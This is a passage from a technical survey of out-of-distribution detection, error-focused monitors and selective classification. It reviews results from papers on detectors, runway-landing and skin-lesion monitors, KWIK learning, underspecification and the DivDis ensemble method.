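Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then counted artistic renderings of known objects, such as cartoons and paintings, as in-distribution. All nine detectors fell below 0.5, so they were more likely to flag a rendering of a known object than a photograph of an unknown one. The maximum softmax probability scored highest, at 0.480, and the others ranged from 0.350 to 0.462. Distance from the training data did not fully explain this result. Three newer detectors still detected the renderings more easily than the new objects when both were at similar distances from the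 nearest training picture, as measured by a separate network.

One of their examples is a photograph of an ostrich. After zooming in, the classifier's answer was still correct and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. A detector called ReAct rated the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the unknown objects, but the zoomed picture as more familiar than only 61% of them.

### Why different detectors win on text

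In text, a change of style might be a move from film reviews to restaurant reviews. Arora, Huang and He compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021). One used a classifier's maximum softmax probability. The other used a language model adapted to the training text and flagged passages whose words the model predicted badly. The classifier's confidence was the better detector on both pairs with new categories. For example, its AUROC was 0.789 for news on unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.602 for the language model. The language model was better on 11 of the 12 pairs where the subject or style had changed but the task had not.

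The explanation starts by dividing a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which don't. If the two are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

p(label | text) ∝ p(semantic features | label) · p(label)

The background doesn't change the prediction because it is equally likely under every label. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and "beautifully" appears in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. A review containing the word then has an 80% chance of being positive. If "book" appears in 0.1% of each, a review with both words still has an 80% chance, because "book" lowers the text's probability by the same factor under both labels. But a language model gives the text a much lower probability because "book" is rare in film reviews.

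So a classifier that has learned the true probabilities already ignores the background, as the second view requires. One of the classifiers, trained on short film reviews, came close to this. Its accuracy was 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of local businesses. Its confidence hardly separated the two kinds of review (AUROC 0.575), and there was no reason it should. The language model separated them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987), so it would have flagged a shift that did not lower accuracy.

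"A change of meaning" has to be read narrowly here, as a change to a meaning that fits none of the classifier's labels. In another test, annotators reversed the sentiment of film reviews with small edits. Arora and colleagues class this as semantic shift, and neither detector was good at spotting it, with AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.535. But an edited review still fits one of the classifier's two labels, so a good classifier would change its answer and remain confident.

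### Counting restyled images as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made this view a rule for evaluating detectors. Restyled pictures of known categories count as in-distribution, so flagging them is an error. In one of their tests, the network is trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and two other collections of digits also count as in-distribution. One of these is SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs that detectors were supposed to flag when the model had learned animals and vehicles. Here the photographs are in-distribution because a house number is a valid input for a model that reads digits.

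Ordinary detectors do much worse under this rule. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.888 for telling pictures of letters from MNIST digits, but only 0.325 when the familiar group also included the restyled digits. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of all the digits also accepted 99.97% of the letters.

Yang, Zhou and Liu designed a score called SEM to avoid this. It uses two sets of features from the same network. Features from the last layer carry information about both meaning and style. From the first layer, SEM takes only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map, which is a grid recording how strongly one simple pattern appears at each place in the picture. These statistics describe colour, contrast and texture but not where anything is, so they mostly capture style. A mixture of bell curves estimates how common each set of features is in the training data.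 If meaning and style are independent, the probability of a picture is the product of the two, and dividing by the probability of the style leaves only the meaning:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(style of x)

If a digit is written in a style 100 times rarer than usual, both probabilities fall by a factor of 100, so SEM stays the same. If a letter in the usual style is 100 times less probable than a digit, only the first probability falls, and SEM drops by log 100, or about 4.6. Yang, Zhou and Liu also fine-tune the network so that its first-layer statistics separate the training style more clearly from artificially altered pictures.

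In separating letters from digits, SEM had an AUROC of 0.995 under the ordinary rule and 0.967 with the restyled digits included. In a medical test, a network learned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and X-rays from two other sources also counted as familiar. SEM separated the X-rays from CT scans with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.113 for the maximum softmax probability. The gain was much smaller for everyday objects. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to separate new kinds of object from known ones, including some that were distorted or taken from another collection, SEM had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.702.

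The style term also provided the best evidence for Ahmed and Courville's complaint about benchmarks. Telling other datasets from MNIST is meant to test whether a detector can recognize new meanings. The style term had almost no information about which digit a picture showed, yet when used alone under the ordinary rule, it had a nearly perfect AUROC of at least 0.997 on all six datasets tested against MNIST.

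Cancelling style hurts detection when the style is itself a good warning. Under the ordinary rule, the maximum softmax probability separated photographs of textures from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.993, while SEM scored only 0.773. The gap may come from SEM's formula. A texture has a very improbable style, so the formula subtracts a very negative number, which raises the score and can offset most of the evidence that the picture isn't a digit.

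The assumption that style and meaning are independent can also fail, as it probably did for the surgical ink and melanomas discussed earlier. Dermatologists use colour to recognise melanoma, so a score that discards colour as style could lose some of the evidence for the diagnosis.

Not all researchers have adopted the full-spectrum rule. Mondal and colleagues still want detectors to catch known categories in new styles. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) takes its familiar pictures from the same source as the training data, so its main results measure detection of unfamiliar datasets but not tolerance of restyled objects. Even on this easier task, results depended heavily on the network. The existing detector ASH-S had an AUROC of 0.897 with one ImageNet classifier and 0.227 with another of a newer design. The paper's own method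 had 0.866 and 0.815 on the same two classifiers. A detector's good result on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

### Categories come in grades

The second view needs a boundary between a new category and an unusual example of an old one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. The training pictures of dogs fit the categories "dog" and "animal" equally well. If the classifier has learned "dog", the cat belongs to a new category, but if it has learned "animal", the cat is an unusual example of a known one.

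Their benchmark avoids such disputes by leaving out the doubtful cases. They removed categories too close to known ones, and they also removed every living thing because ImageNet's hierarchy classifies organisms inconsistently. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it also excludes breeds and species, where the boundary is hardest to draw.

In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) trained a classifier on 20 dog breeds and tested whether detectors could flag five others. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.611 when the network was trained from scratch and 0.887 when it was pretrained on ImageNet. But ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some of the five, and they left this overlap in place because it could easily happen in practice. The pretrained network may therefore have done better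 partly because it had already seen some of the "new" breeds.

Defenders of this view reply that the classifier's purpose settles these cases. An app that names breeds should flag a breed missing from its list, while an app that counts dogs should count the dog as usual. A rare subtype of melanoma is a new category for a classifier that names subtypes, but not for one that only decides whether a lesion needs a biopsy. The dog and vehicle classifier is ambiguous only until somebody decides how its answers will be used. This is a good reply, but it means that the pictures and labels aren't always enough to define a semantic shift. Someone also has to specify the purpose, and conveying it to the model is a separate problem.

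A liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, is a harder case. Ahmed and Courville suggest that a model trained only on lions and tigers should give each a probability of 50%. That is sensible if the question is which species the animal resembles. If the question is which species it belongs to, both answers are wrong and 50% is too high for either. A distant animal that is equally likely to be a lion or a tiger would get the same probabilities, even though one of the answers is right. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should refer both animals. The difference still matters to the person who receives the referral, because a better photograph would show whether the distant animal is a lion or a tiger, but would not make either answer right for the liger.

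### A known disease in an unreadable picture

Suppose a photograph of a melanoma is so blurred that nobody could recognise it. Melanoma is one of the classifier's known classes, and Ahmed and Courville include camera artefacts among the things a model should be robust to. Yet no model can recover detail that the picture doesn't contain. Full-spectrum evaluation has the same problem, because it counts corrupted pictures of known objects as familiar. If some of them are unrecognisable, flagging them still counts as an error.

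One could reply that severe blur does change the meaning, because it removes the evidence for the diagnosis. But then whether a change in image quality counts as a change of meaning depends on the image. The same blur might hide the signs of one lesion and leave another easy to diagnose, so the developer can't decide in advance which factors to ignore.

A better reply separates deciding whether a condition is known from deciding which condition it is. A detector can accept the photograph as showing some known condition while the classifier gives melanoma a probability of only 55%. The system then refers the patient because the diagnosis is uncertain, without claiming that the condition is new. This reply keeps the second view as a rule for detectors but gives up the claim that only a change of meaning should lower confidence. It doesn't settle how far confidence should fall as a picture gets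 worse.

Some changes cause errors even though the answer can still be worked out from the input. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it sentence pairs from a different source. They class this mainly as a background shift, since the task is nearly the same, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Defenders of the second view can say that the fault is in the model and that its developers should make it more robust. Until they do, this model should be less confident, even though nothing relevant to the answer has changed. If an error counts ten times as much as a referral, as earlier, answering has an expected loss of 3.25 per case, compared with 1 for a referral.

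## The view that only shifts that make the model wrong count

On the third view, only the model's errors matter. A monitor is there to stop wrong answers from reaching a doctor or a pilot, so it should reject the inputs that the model gets wrong and accept the ones it gets right. How unusual an input looks doesn't matter, nor does whether its meaning or only its style has changed.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection was only ever a substitute for finding errors. They want to look for errors directly, partly because nobody can say where "out of distribution" begins. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in that series marks the point where the pictures become OOD, but one can check whether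 the classifier is right about each picture.

### Model scope

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D(f) = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor accepts all inputs in D(f), the model's scope, and rejects all others. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures make different mistakes, so they have different scopes and need different monitors.

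An input can be familiar or shifted, and the model can be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases. Vollmer and colleagues photographed 350 lesions with two devices, which provides a count for each case.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (dermatoscope) | 279 | 71 |
| Shifted (ordinary camera) | 241 | 109 |

A perfect OOD detector accepts every familiar picture (top row), including 71 that the classifier gets wrong, and rejects every shifted one (bottom row), including 241 that it gets right. A perfect model-scope monitor accepts all 520 correct diagnoses (left column) and rejects all 180 errors (right column). If the shift were a new disease, the classifier would be wrong about every shifted picture, so the detector and the monitor would differ only on the 71 familiar pictures it gets wrong.

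Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the same test, which they call model-specific detection, and show that it includes rival rules as special cases. Hsu and colleagues wanted a detector to flag sketches of known objects, which is the right policy for a classifier that gets every familiar photograph right and every sketch wrong. The full-spectrum rule accepts the sketches, which is right for a classifier that gets them all right. Real classifiers are somewhere in between, so the monitor should accept a sketch of a dog if its classifier recognises it, but reject the same sketch if a weaker classifier labels it a cat. The same test covers the blurred melanoma that was a problem for the full-spectrum rule, since the monitor should reject the image if the classifier gets it wrong.

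### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured how far a perfect OOD detector would be from a perfect monitor. They used two networks each for classifying CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and house numbers, and tested every network on nine OOD datasets: three with new categories, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three with adversarial attacks. Nobody has a perfect detector, so they simulated one by rejecting the pictures they knew were OOD.

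They then calculated recall, the share of the classifier's errors that the detector rejects, and precision, the share of rejected pictures that are errors. For pictures from new categories, precision was always 1, because the classifier can't be right about them. But median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests a flawless detector let through more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for altered pictures and attacks, and precision also fell because the classifier was still right about many of the rejected pictures.

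A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags only pictures of new objects, so it misses the classifier's mistakes on familiar pictures. The share of errors it catches therefore depends on how common new objects are. Suppose a classifier with 93% accuracy on familiar pictures receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 pictures of new objects. It gets 700 familiar pictures and all the new ones wrong, and the detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. With only 1,000 new objects, the detector catches 1,000 of 1,700 errors, or 59%. Test sets full of new objects thus make OOD detection look safer than it would be in a clinic that rarely sees a new disease.

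The definition of scope also suggests an easy way to improve monitors. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so the monitor learns to accept inputs like those. The Outside-the-Box monitor, for example, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training pictures and rejects anything outside them. A few misclassified outliers can make the boxes much larger. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified pictures, average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain was consistent across the 54 tests.

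### Detectors that change places

The ranking of two detectors can reverse depending on whether misclassified pictures count as in-distribution. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, compared the maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a detector that uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the network's loss is to small changes in its weights. They made the comparison twice, with the same ImageNet classifier and the same four collections of pictures from new categories. When every ImageNet validation picture counted as in-distribution, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 27.54 points worse than GradNorm's. When only correctly classified pictures counted, it was 16.55 points better.

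The reversal comes from how FPR95 sets the threshold. Suppose the classifier gets 200 of 1,000 validation pictures wrong. Accepting 95% of the pictures means accepting 950, including at least 150 errors. The maximum softmax probability tends to be low for errors, so the threshold has to drop a long way to accept that many, and it then accepts many new objects too. If only the 800 correct pictures count, the threshold has to accept just 760 of them and can stay higher. The usual measure thus penalises a detector for giving low scores to the classifier's mistakes. Averly and Chao also found that misclassified familiar pictures normally have lower scores than correctly classified ones.

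Zhu and colleagues then tested nine detectors with 45 classifiers on eight datasets, including corrupted and restyled pictures of known objects. They measured the share of pictures on which a detector either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. No detector consistently beat the maximum softmax probability by a significant margin, and small leads depended on the threshold. With the VGG19 network and a threshold that accepted 99% of correctly classified training pictures, the average error rate was 31.8% for the maximum softmax probability and 33.7% for ReAct. With a threshold that accepted 95%, the rates were 21.8% and 21.2%. These averages also depend on the choice of datasets. Four of the eight contained only new categories, so a detector that rejected everything would have made no errors on those four.

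Different detectors are good at finding different kinds of failure. In Averly and Chao's experiments, the best detector for new objects was often not the best for misclassified pictures of known objects. Maximum softmax probability often beat newer methods on the misclassified pictures. Guérin and colleagues found that Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of out-of-distribution pictures.

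Jaeger and colleagues, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), ranked about a dozen confidence scores separately for each type of shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the maximum logit ranked twelfth on ordinary test pictures and eleventh on corrupted ones, but first or second on the three sets of pictures from new categories.

A possible reason is that the maximum logit doesn't reflect how close the other logits are. Suppose a picture gets logits of 10 and 9.9 for two categories and much lower ones for the rest. The high logits suggest that it closely resembles something the network was trained to recognize, but its top softmax probability is only about 52%, because the two logits are nearly equal. A second picture with logits of 4 and 0, and much lower ones for the rest, has a top probability of 98%. Ranking by maximum logit therefore rates the first picture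 as safer, although the network is much more likely to misclassify it.

### Rejecting mistakes and unknown diseases together

Selective classification is the study of models that may decline to answer. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. If a classifier answers for 800 of 1,000 patients and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%. A stricter threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers risk.

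Chow's rule gives the best trade-off if the probabilities are right and every patient has a known disease. Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to a mixture of known and unknown diseases. Write p for the probability of the best answer, assuming that the disease is a known one. Let P_in(x) be the density of picture x among known diseases and P_out(x) its density among unknown ones. Suppose a wrong answer about a known disease has a loss of a, any answer about an unknown disease has a loss of b, and referring a patient with a known disease has a loss of c. Referring a patient with an unknown disease is the right outcome and has no loss. For picture x, the two options have these expected losses:

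answer: a · (1 − p) · P_in(x) + b · P_out(x)

refer: c · P_in(x)

Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the combined rule. With r = P_out(x)/P_in(x), the system refers the patient when

a · (1 − p) + b · r > c

The first term is Chow's rule, and the second adds the evidence that the disease is new. Take a = 10 and c = 1, as before. If a fifth of patients have unknown diseases, there is one such patient for every four with known diseases, so an error with a loss of 10 gives b = 10/4 = 2.5. The system then refers a patient with p = 0.95 only if r is above 0.2, and a patient with p = 0.99 only if r is above 0.36. Below p = 0.9 it always refers, even if the disease is certainly a known one.

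A softmax probability can supply p but not r. Estimating r, like using a likelihood-ratio detector, requires a guess about what unknown diseases look like. The rule also fails if p is wrong. Suppose a new camera reduces the classifier's accuracy to 80% on a group of pictures while p stays at 0.95. The system would still answer whenever r was below 0.2, although referring would have a lower expected loss. Averly and Chao therefore include restyled pictures of known objects in their evaluation, but they test existing scores instead of deriving a new rule.

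### Finding a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor for detecting when a landing system has failed to find the runway in camera images. An operating-conditions monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within the planned approach. An OOD monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content are extreme compared with the training images. A model-scope monitor rejects an image if the network's internal features fall outside boxes built from its correct detections.

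The network had to draw a box around the runway, and an image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or placed a box inaccurately. It was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images of runways that it had not seen in training. The table gives the results per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 22% |
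| OOD | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give a share of about 20%, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. The model-scope monitor was nearly twice as good, but it missed 162 of the 202 errors. The three together still missed 105. If each missed error had a loss of 10 and each rejection a loss of 1, using all three would give a total loss of 1,458 per 1,000 images, compared with 1,000 for rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

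Corrupting the images changed the ranking. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 816 of every 1,000 images, and the OOD monitor rejected all of them, right and wrong. The model-scope monitor rejected 47 of the 816 errors and 85 of the 184 correct answers, so it was far more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. The model-scope monitor depends on the network's own features, which the noise also disturbs. But the OOD monitor rejected too many images under milder changes. Medium fog raised the number of errors only from 202 to 261, but the monitor rejected 786 images, including 587 that the network had got right.

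Dario and colleagues recommend first using the OOD monitor to remove badly degraded images, then using the model-scope monitor on the rest. This is consistent with Guérin and colleagues, who use model scope as a standard for judging monitors and don't require any particular method. By that standard, measuring brightness was the better way to find errors in the noisy images.

### Nobody knows the errors in advance

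One objection is that nobody can apply the definition while the system is running. Dario and colleagues call it "purely theoretical" because it requires the right answer for every possible input, and a clinic uses a classifier because it doesn't have those answers.

Guérin and colleagues reply that labelled test data are enough to compare monitors. This is fair, since judging an OOD detector also requires someone to say which test inputs are OOD. But the developer has to choose a monitor's threshold before it goes into use, without seeing the errors that future shifts will cause.

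In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors against nine threats, such as new categories, blur and adversarial attacks, and chose each monitor's threshold in several ways. Thresholds worked best when the developer had both familiar pictures and examples of the threat the monitor was about to face. They worked less well without those examples, so tuning a monitor on the same shift used to test it overstates how well it would handle an unexpected shift.

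Adding the eight other threats did not reliably help. The best way to choose a threshold without knowing the threat was to use only familiar pictures and maximise the geometric mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects everything gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so its geometric mean is 0. Dang and colleagues think the other threats made it harder to choose a threshold because some altered pictures a lot without causing errors, while others caused errors with changes too small to see. Errors on familiar pictures were still useful, because this method balanced the two rates better than the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers.

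### Right by luck or for a bad reason

Suppose 100 photographs are too blurred for anyone to read, half of them show melanomas, and the classifier answers "benign" every time. It is right on 50 of them, so by this view's definition 50 photographs are within the classifier's scope and 50 are outside. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two groups, so no monitor could separate them except by luck, and the sensible confidence is 50% for every photograph.

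One can repair the definition by replacing the outcome with a probability. An input is then within scope if

P(f(x) ≠ Y | x) ≤ t

where t is the error rate the user will tolerate. With errors ten times as bad as referrals, t is 10%, and all 100 photographs are out of scope. This is close to how Dario and colleagues first describe scope, as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate". The drawback is that one correct answer no longer shows that an input is within scope. The developer has to estimate error rates from groups of similar inputs, and someone has to decide which inputs are similar. The original definition also works better on large test sets than the example suggests. If clear photographs have an error rate of 5% and blurred ones 50%, a monitor that rejects the blurred ones will do well even though half of its rejections count as mistakes.

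This view has more difficulty with correct answers reached for bad reasons. Suppose a classifier calls a lesion malignant because of the surgeon's ink, and the lesion is a melanoma. The answer is right, so the view counts the picture as within scope. The error rate for inked pictures may also be low as long as most inked lesions are melanomas, but it will rise if surgeons begin to mark harmless moles.

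Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, deal with bad reasons by counting an input as within scope if the network has found the features it should be using, whether or not its answer is correct. Their network locates the corners of a runway. They broke its internal features into 512 recurring patterns and looked at how often each appeared in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed the half that appeared most evenly across the four sources as relevant to the task, and the other half as style.

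Their monitor checked for only 34 of these patterns and separated images that contained the runway corners from images that didn't with an AUROC of 0.96. But a network can't be right about corners that are outside the image, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would flag a right answer given for a bad reason. Valentin and colleagues had classed about 22% of the monitor's patterns as style.

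Someone who cares only about errors can say that a classifier's bad reason matters because it will cause errors later, and that the remedy is to test the classifier on inked moles. That would work for ink, but someone would have to suspect that ink was a problem before thinking to run the test.

### Every retraining moves the line

Retraining a classifier changes its scope. Suppose the old and new versions each get 900 of the same 1,000 pictures right but have no errors in common. Accuracy is the same, but the monitor's correct decision changes on 200 pictures. A list of errors therefore goes out of date with each update, while a list of new diseases stays valid for every classifier trained on the same known diseases. Developers must also refit a monitor that uses the classifier's internal features, because retraining changes those features.

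Defenders of model scope would say that the set of shifts that count should change when the model does. Once a clinic has retrained its classifier on pictures from the ordinary camera, it should stop sending patients to a dermatologist just because that camera was used. Updating the list of shifts takes little work, since the developer only has to run the new classifier on stored, labelled pictures. Fitting and testing the monitor again takes more work, but a monitor that uses a network's features needs this after retraining whichever view its developer holds.

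It remains hard to tell whether a better result comes from the detector or the classifier. Averly and Chao found that the more robust a classifier was to restyled pictures, the easier it was to detect its remaining errors on them. A new detector tested on a more robust classifier could therefore look better than an old one even if it would do no better on the same classifier. Zhu and colleagues found that some detectors nearly failed on one classifier and were the best on another. They recommend treating the choice of classifier as part of the detection method.

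## The view that confidence should fall where the training data leave the answer undecided

Suppose every melanoma in a training set has surgical ink around it and no benign mole does. A classifier that recognises melanomas and one that recognises ink would both score perfectly on these pictures, and testing them on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. But they would disagree about a benign mole with ink around it. On the fourth view, a shift should lower confidence when rules that fit the training data equally well disagree in this way about the new input.

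Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a simpler example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. The training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a rule based on the animal fits all of them, and so does a rule based on the background. For a cow on sand, the animal rule gives "cow" and the background rule gives "camel". If the two rules are equally plausible, each answer should get 50%. For a cow on grass taken with a new camera, both rules give "cow", so confidence should stay the same, however odd the colours look.

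A detector that looks for any departure from the training data might flag both photographs. One that looks only for a change of meaning should flag neither, because a cow is a known category. If only errors count, the cow on sand is a problem for a classifier that learned the background rule but not for one that learned the animal rule. Under the fourth view, both classifiers should be less confident, because even the one that is right had no evidence for preferring its rule. Labeling a single cow on sand would remedy this by showing which rule is correct.

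### What the examples settle

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a formal standard for learning algorithms, known as KWIK. The algorithm receives one input at a time and either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then sees the correct label, possibly with noise. All its answers must be within a tolerance ε of the truth, except for a small probability δ that the whole run fails. It may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times, since otherwise it could succeed by never answering. Inputs need not come from the same distribution as earlier ones, and an adversary may even choose them.

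The simplest general method keeps a list of all the rules that might be true and applies every remaining rule to each input. If the rules agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it requests the label and removes the rules that were wrong. Each request removes at least one rule, so with 90 possible rules it makes at most 89 requests.

An algorithm need not ask about an input just because it is new, since the training data may already determine the answer. In an example from Li, Littman and Walsh, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three known numbers, and the algorithm has to learn the weights. It has seen that a road with the numbers (1,1,1) costs 3 and a road with (1,0,0) costs 1. A road with (0,1,1) is new, but its numbers are those of the first road minus those of the second, so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. A road with (0,0,1) is also new, but the data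 don't determine its cost. Weights of (1,2,0) and (1,1,1) both fit the data, and they give costs of 0 and 1.

This caution can make learning much slower. Suppose the correct rule is "yes if certain features are all present", and there are 40 features to choose from. An algorithm that is allowed to guess can learn the rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2 to the power of 20 questions, or about a million.

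The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is on the list. If it isn't, all the remaining rules can give the same wrong answer. According to *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the number of labels needed by an extension that drops this assumption can grow exponentially with the number of input features, even for simple weighted sums.

### Sunny tanks and wild cats

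Taylor and colleagues call the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect when its training data don't determine the answer, and ask a person only then. They illustrate the problem with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It learned to recognise the weather instead, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask what to do about them. They also report a similar case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory, where a classifier identified types of bug by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

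The training data can also leave the meaning of a label undecided. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a cat classifier whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. Those pictures fit both "house cat" and "any cat" as the meaning of the label, and the two meanings give different answers for a lynx. On the fourth view, the system should ask which meaning is intended when given a picture of a lynx.

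Such ambiguity is common in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable. But even two runs of the same procedure can produce models that behave differently after deployment, as Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* explains. D'Amour and colleagues found examples of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

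### Splitting uncertainty in two

A Bayesian model gives each rule a weight. It multiplies each rule's prior weight by the probability that the rule gave to the observed labels, then rescales the results to add up to one. The new weights are called the posterior. The animal rule and the background rule both predict every training label perfectly, so their relative weights stay the same however many more cows on grass the model sees. One labelled cow on sand would reduce the background rule's weight to zero.

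To answer a question, the model averages the rules' probabilities using these weights. The uncertainty of the average splits into two parts. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain answer has 0. With θ standing for a rule, Li and colleagues give the split as

H(average of p(y|x,θ)) = average of H(p(y|x,θ)) + I(Y;θ)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains within each rule, called aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the label and the rule, which measures how much the rules disagree. It is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, which the right additional training data would remove.

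For the cow on sand, the two rules' predictions average to 50–50, so the total is 1 bit. Each rule gives its own answer 100%, so the first term is 0 and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. For the cow on grass with the new camera, all three quantities are 0. If a picture is so blurred that both rules give 50–50, the total is again 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0. If one rule gives "cow" 90% and the other 10%, the total is still 1 bit, of which 0.47 comes from uncertainty within the rules and 0.53 from disagreement between them.

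Chow's rule for when to refer a case uses the average probability, so it refers both the cow on sand and the blurred picture. So disagreement can't be the only reason for low confidence. Disagreement shows which doubts more training examples could remove. Labelled pictures of cows on sand would settle the first case, but the blurred picture needs a sharper photograph.

A modern network has millions of weights, so developers can't list every rule it might represent. They approximate the posterior instead. The most popular approximation is a deep ensemble, made by training the same network several times from different random starting points and averaging the predictions. It works only if the copies learn different rules. If all five networks in an ensemble learn the background rule, they will all classify the cow on sand as a camel, and the mutual information will be 0.

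### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen, because separately trained networks share a preference for simple rules. Their method, DivDis, makes the rules differ on purpose. It uses one network with two or more output layers, called heads, and a set of unlabelled pictures from the place where the model will work. In training, it minimises

Σ (error on labelled pictures) + λ₁ Σ I(head i; head j) + λ₂ Σ (imbalance)

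The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second makes the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures statistically independent. The third stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

Suppose the unlabelled set has 25 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 25 camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on 50 pictures and disagree on 50, so one head's answer gives no information about the other's, and their mutual information is 0. Maximising disagreement instead wouldn't work, because the head that disagrees most with the animal head is its exact opposite, which uses the same feature and reverses the answer. The opposite head's mutual information with the animal head is 1 bit, the same as an identical copy's.

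After training, a person labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, which they altered so that every training waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better network raised that only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Both methods used labels to choose, so the gain came from DivDis having learned a better rule.

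In a less artificial test, the method learned to recognise tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and was then applied to images from another. It was right on 90.4% of them, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. It did worse on photographs of celebrities' faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1% on that measure if the developers could use group labels to tune it and 40.6% if they couldn't.

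These results measure the accuracy of the chosen head. They don't test whether a model should abstain when the heads disagree, although that is an obvious use of the disagreement. The method also needs unlabelled pictures that break the old pattern, since the heads would agree on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand.

Independence doesn't guarantee that the heads differ in a sensible way, either. Suppose a new camera took half of the 100 unlabelled pictures, balanced across the four combinations. A head that applied the animal rule to the old camera's pictures and the opposite rule to the new camera's would fit the training labels, give each answer equally often and be independent of the animal head. It would satisfy the formula just as well as the background head does. The network's tendency to learn simple rules probably makes such a head unlikely, so the method still depends on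 the tendency it is meant to counteract.

### What recent tests measure

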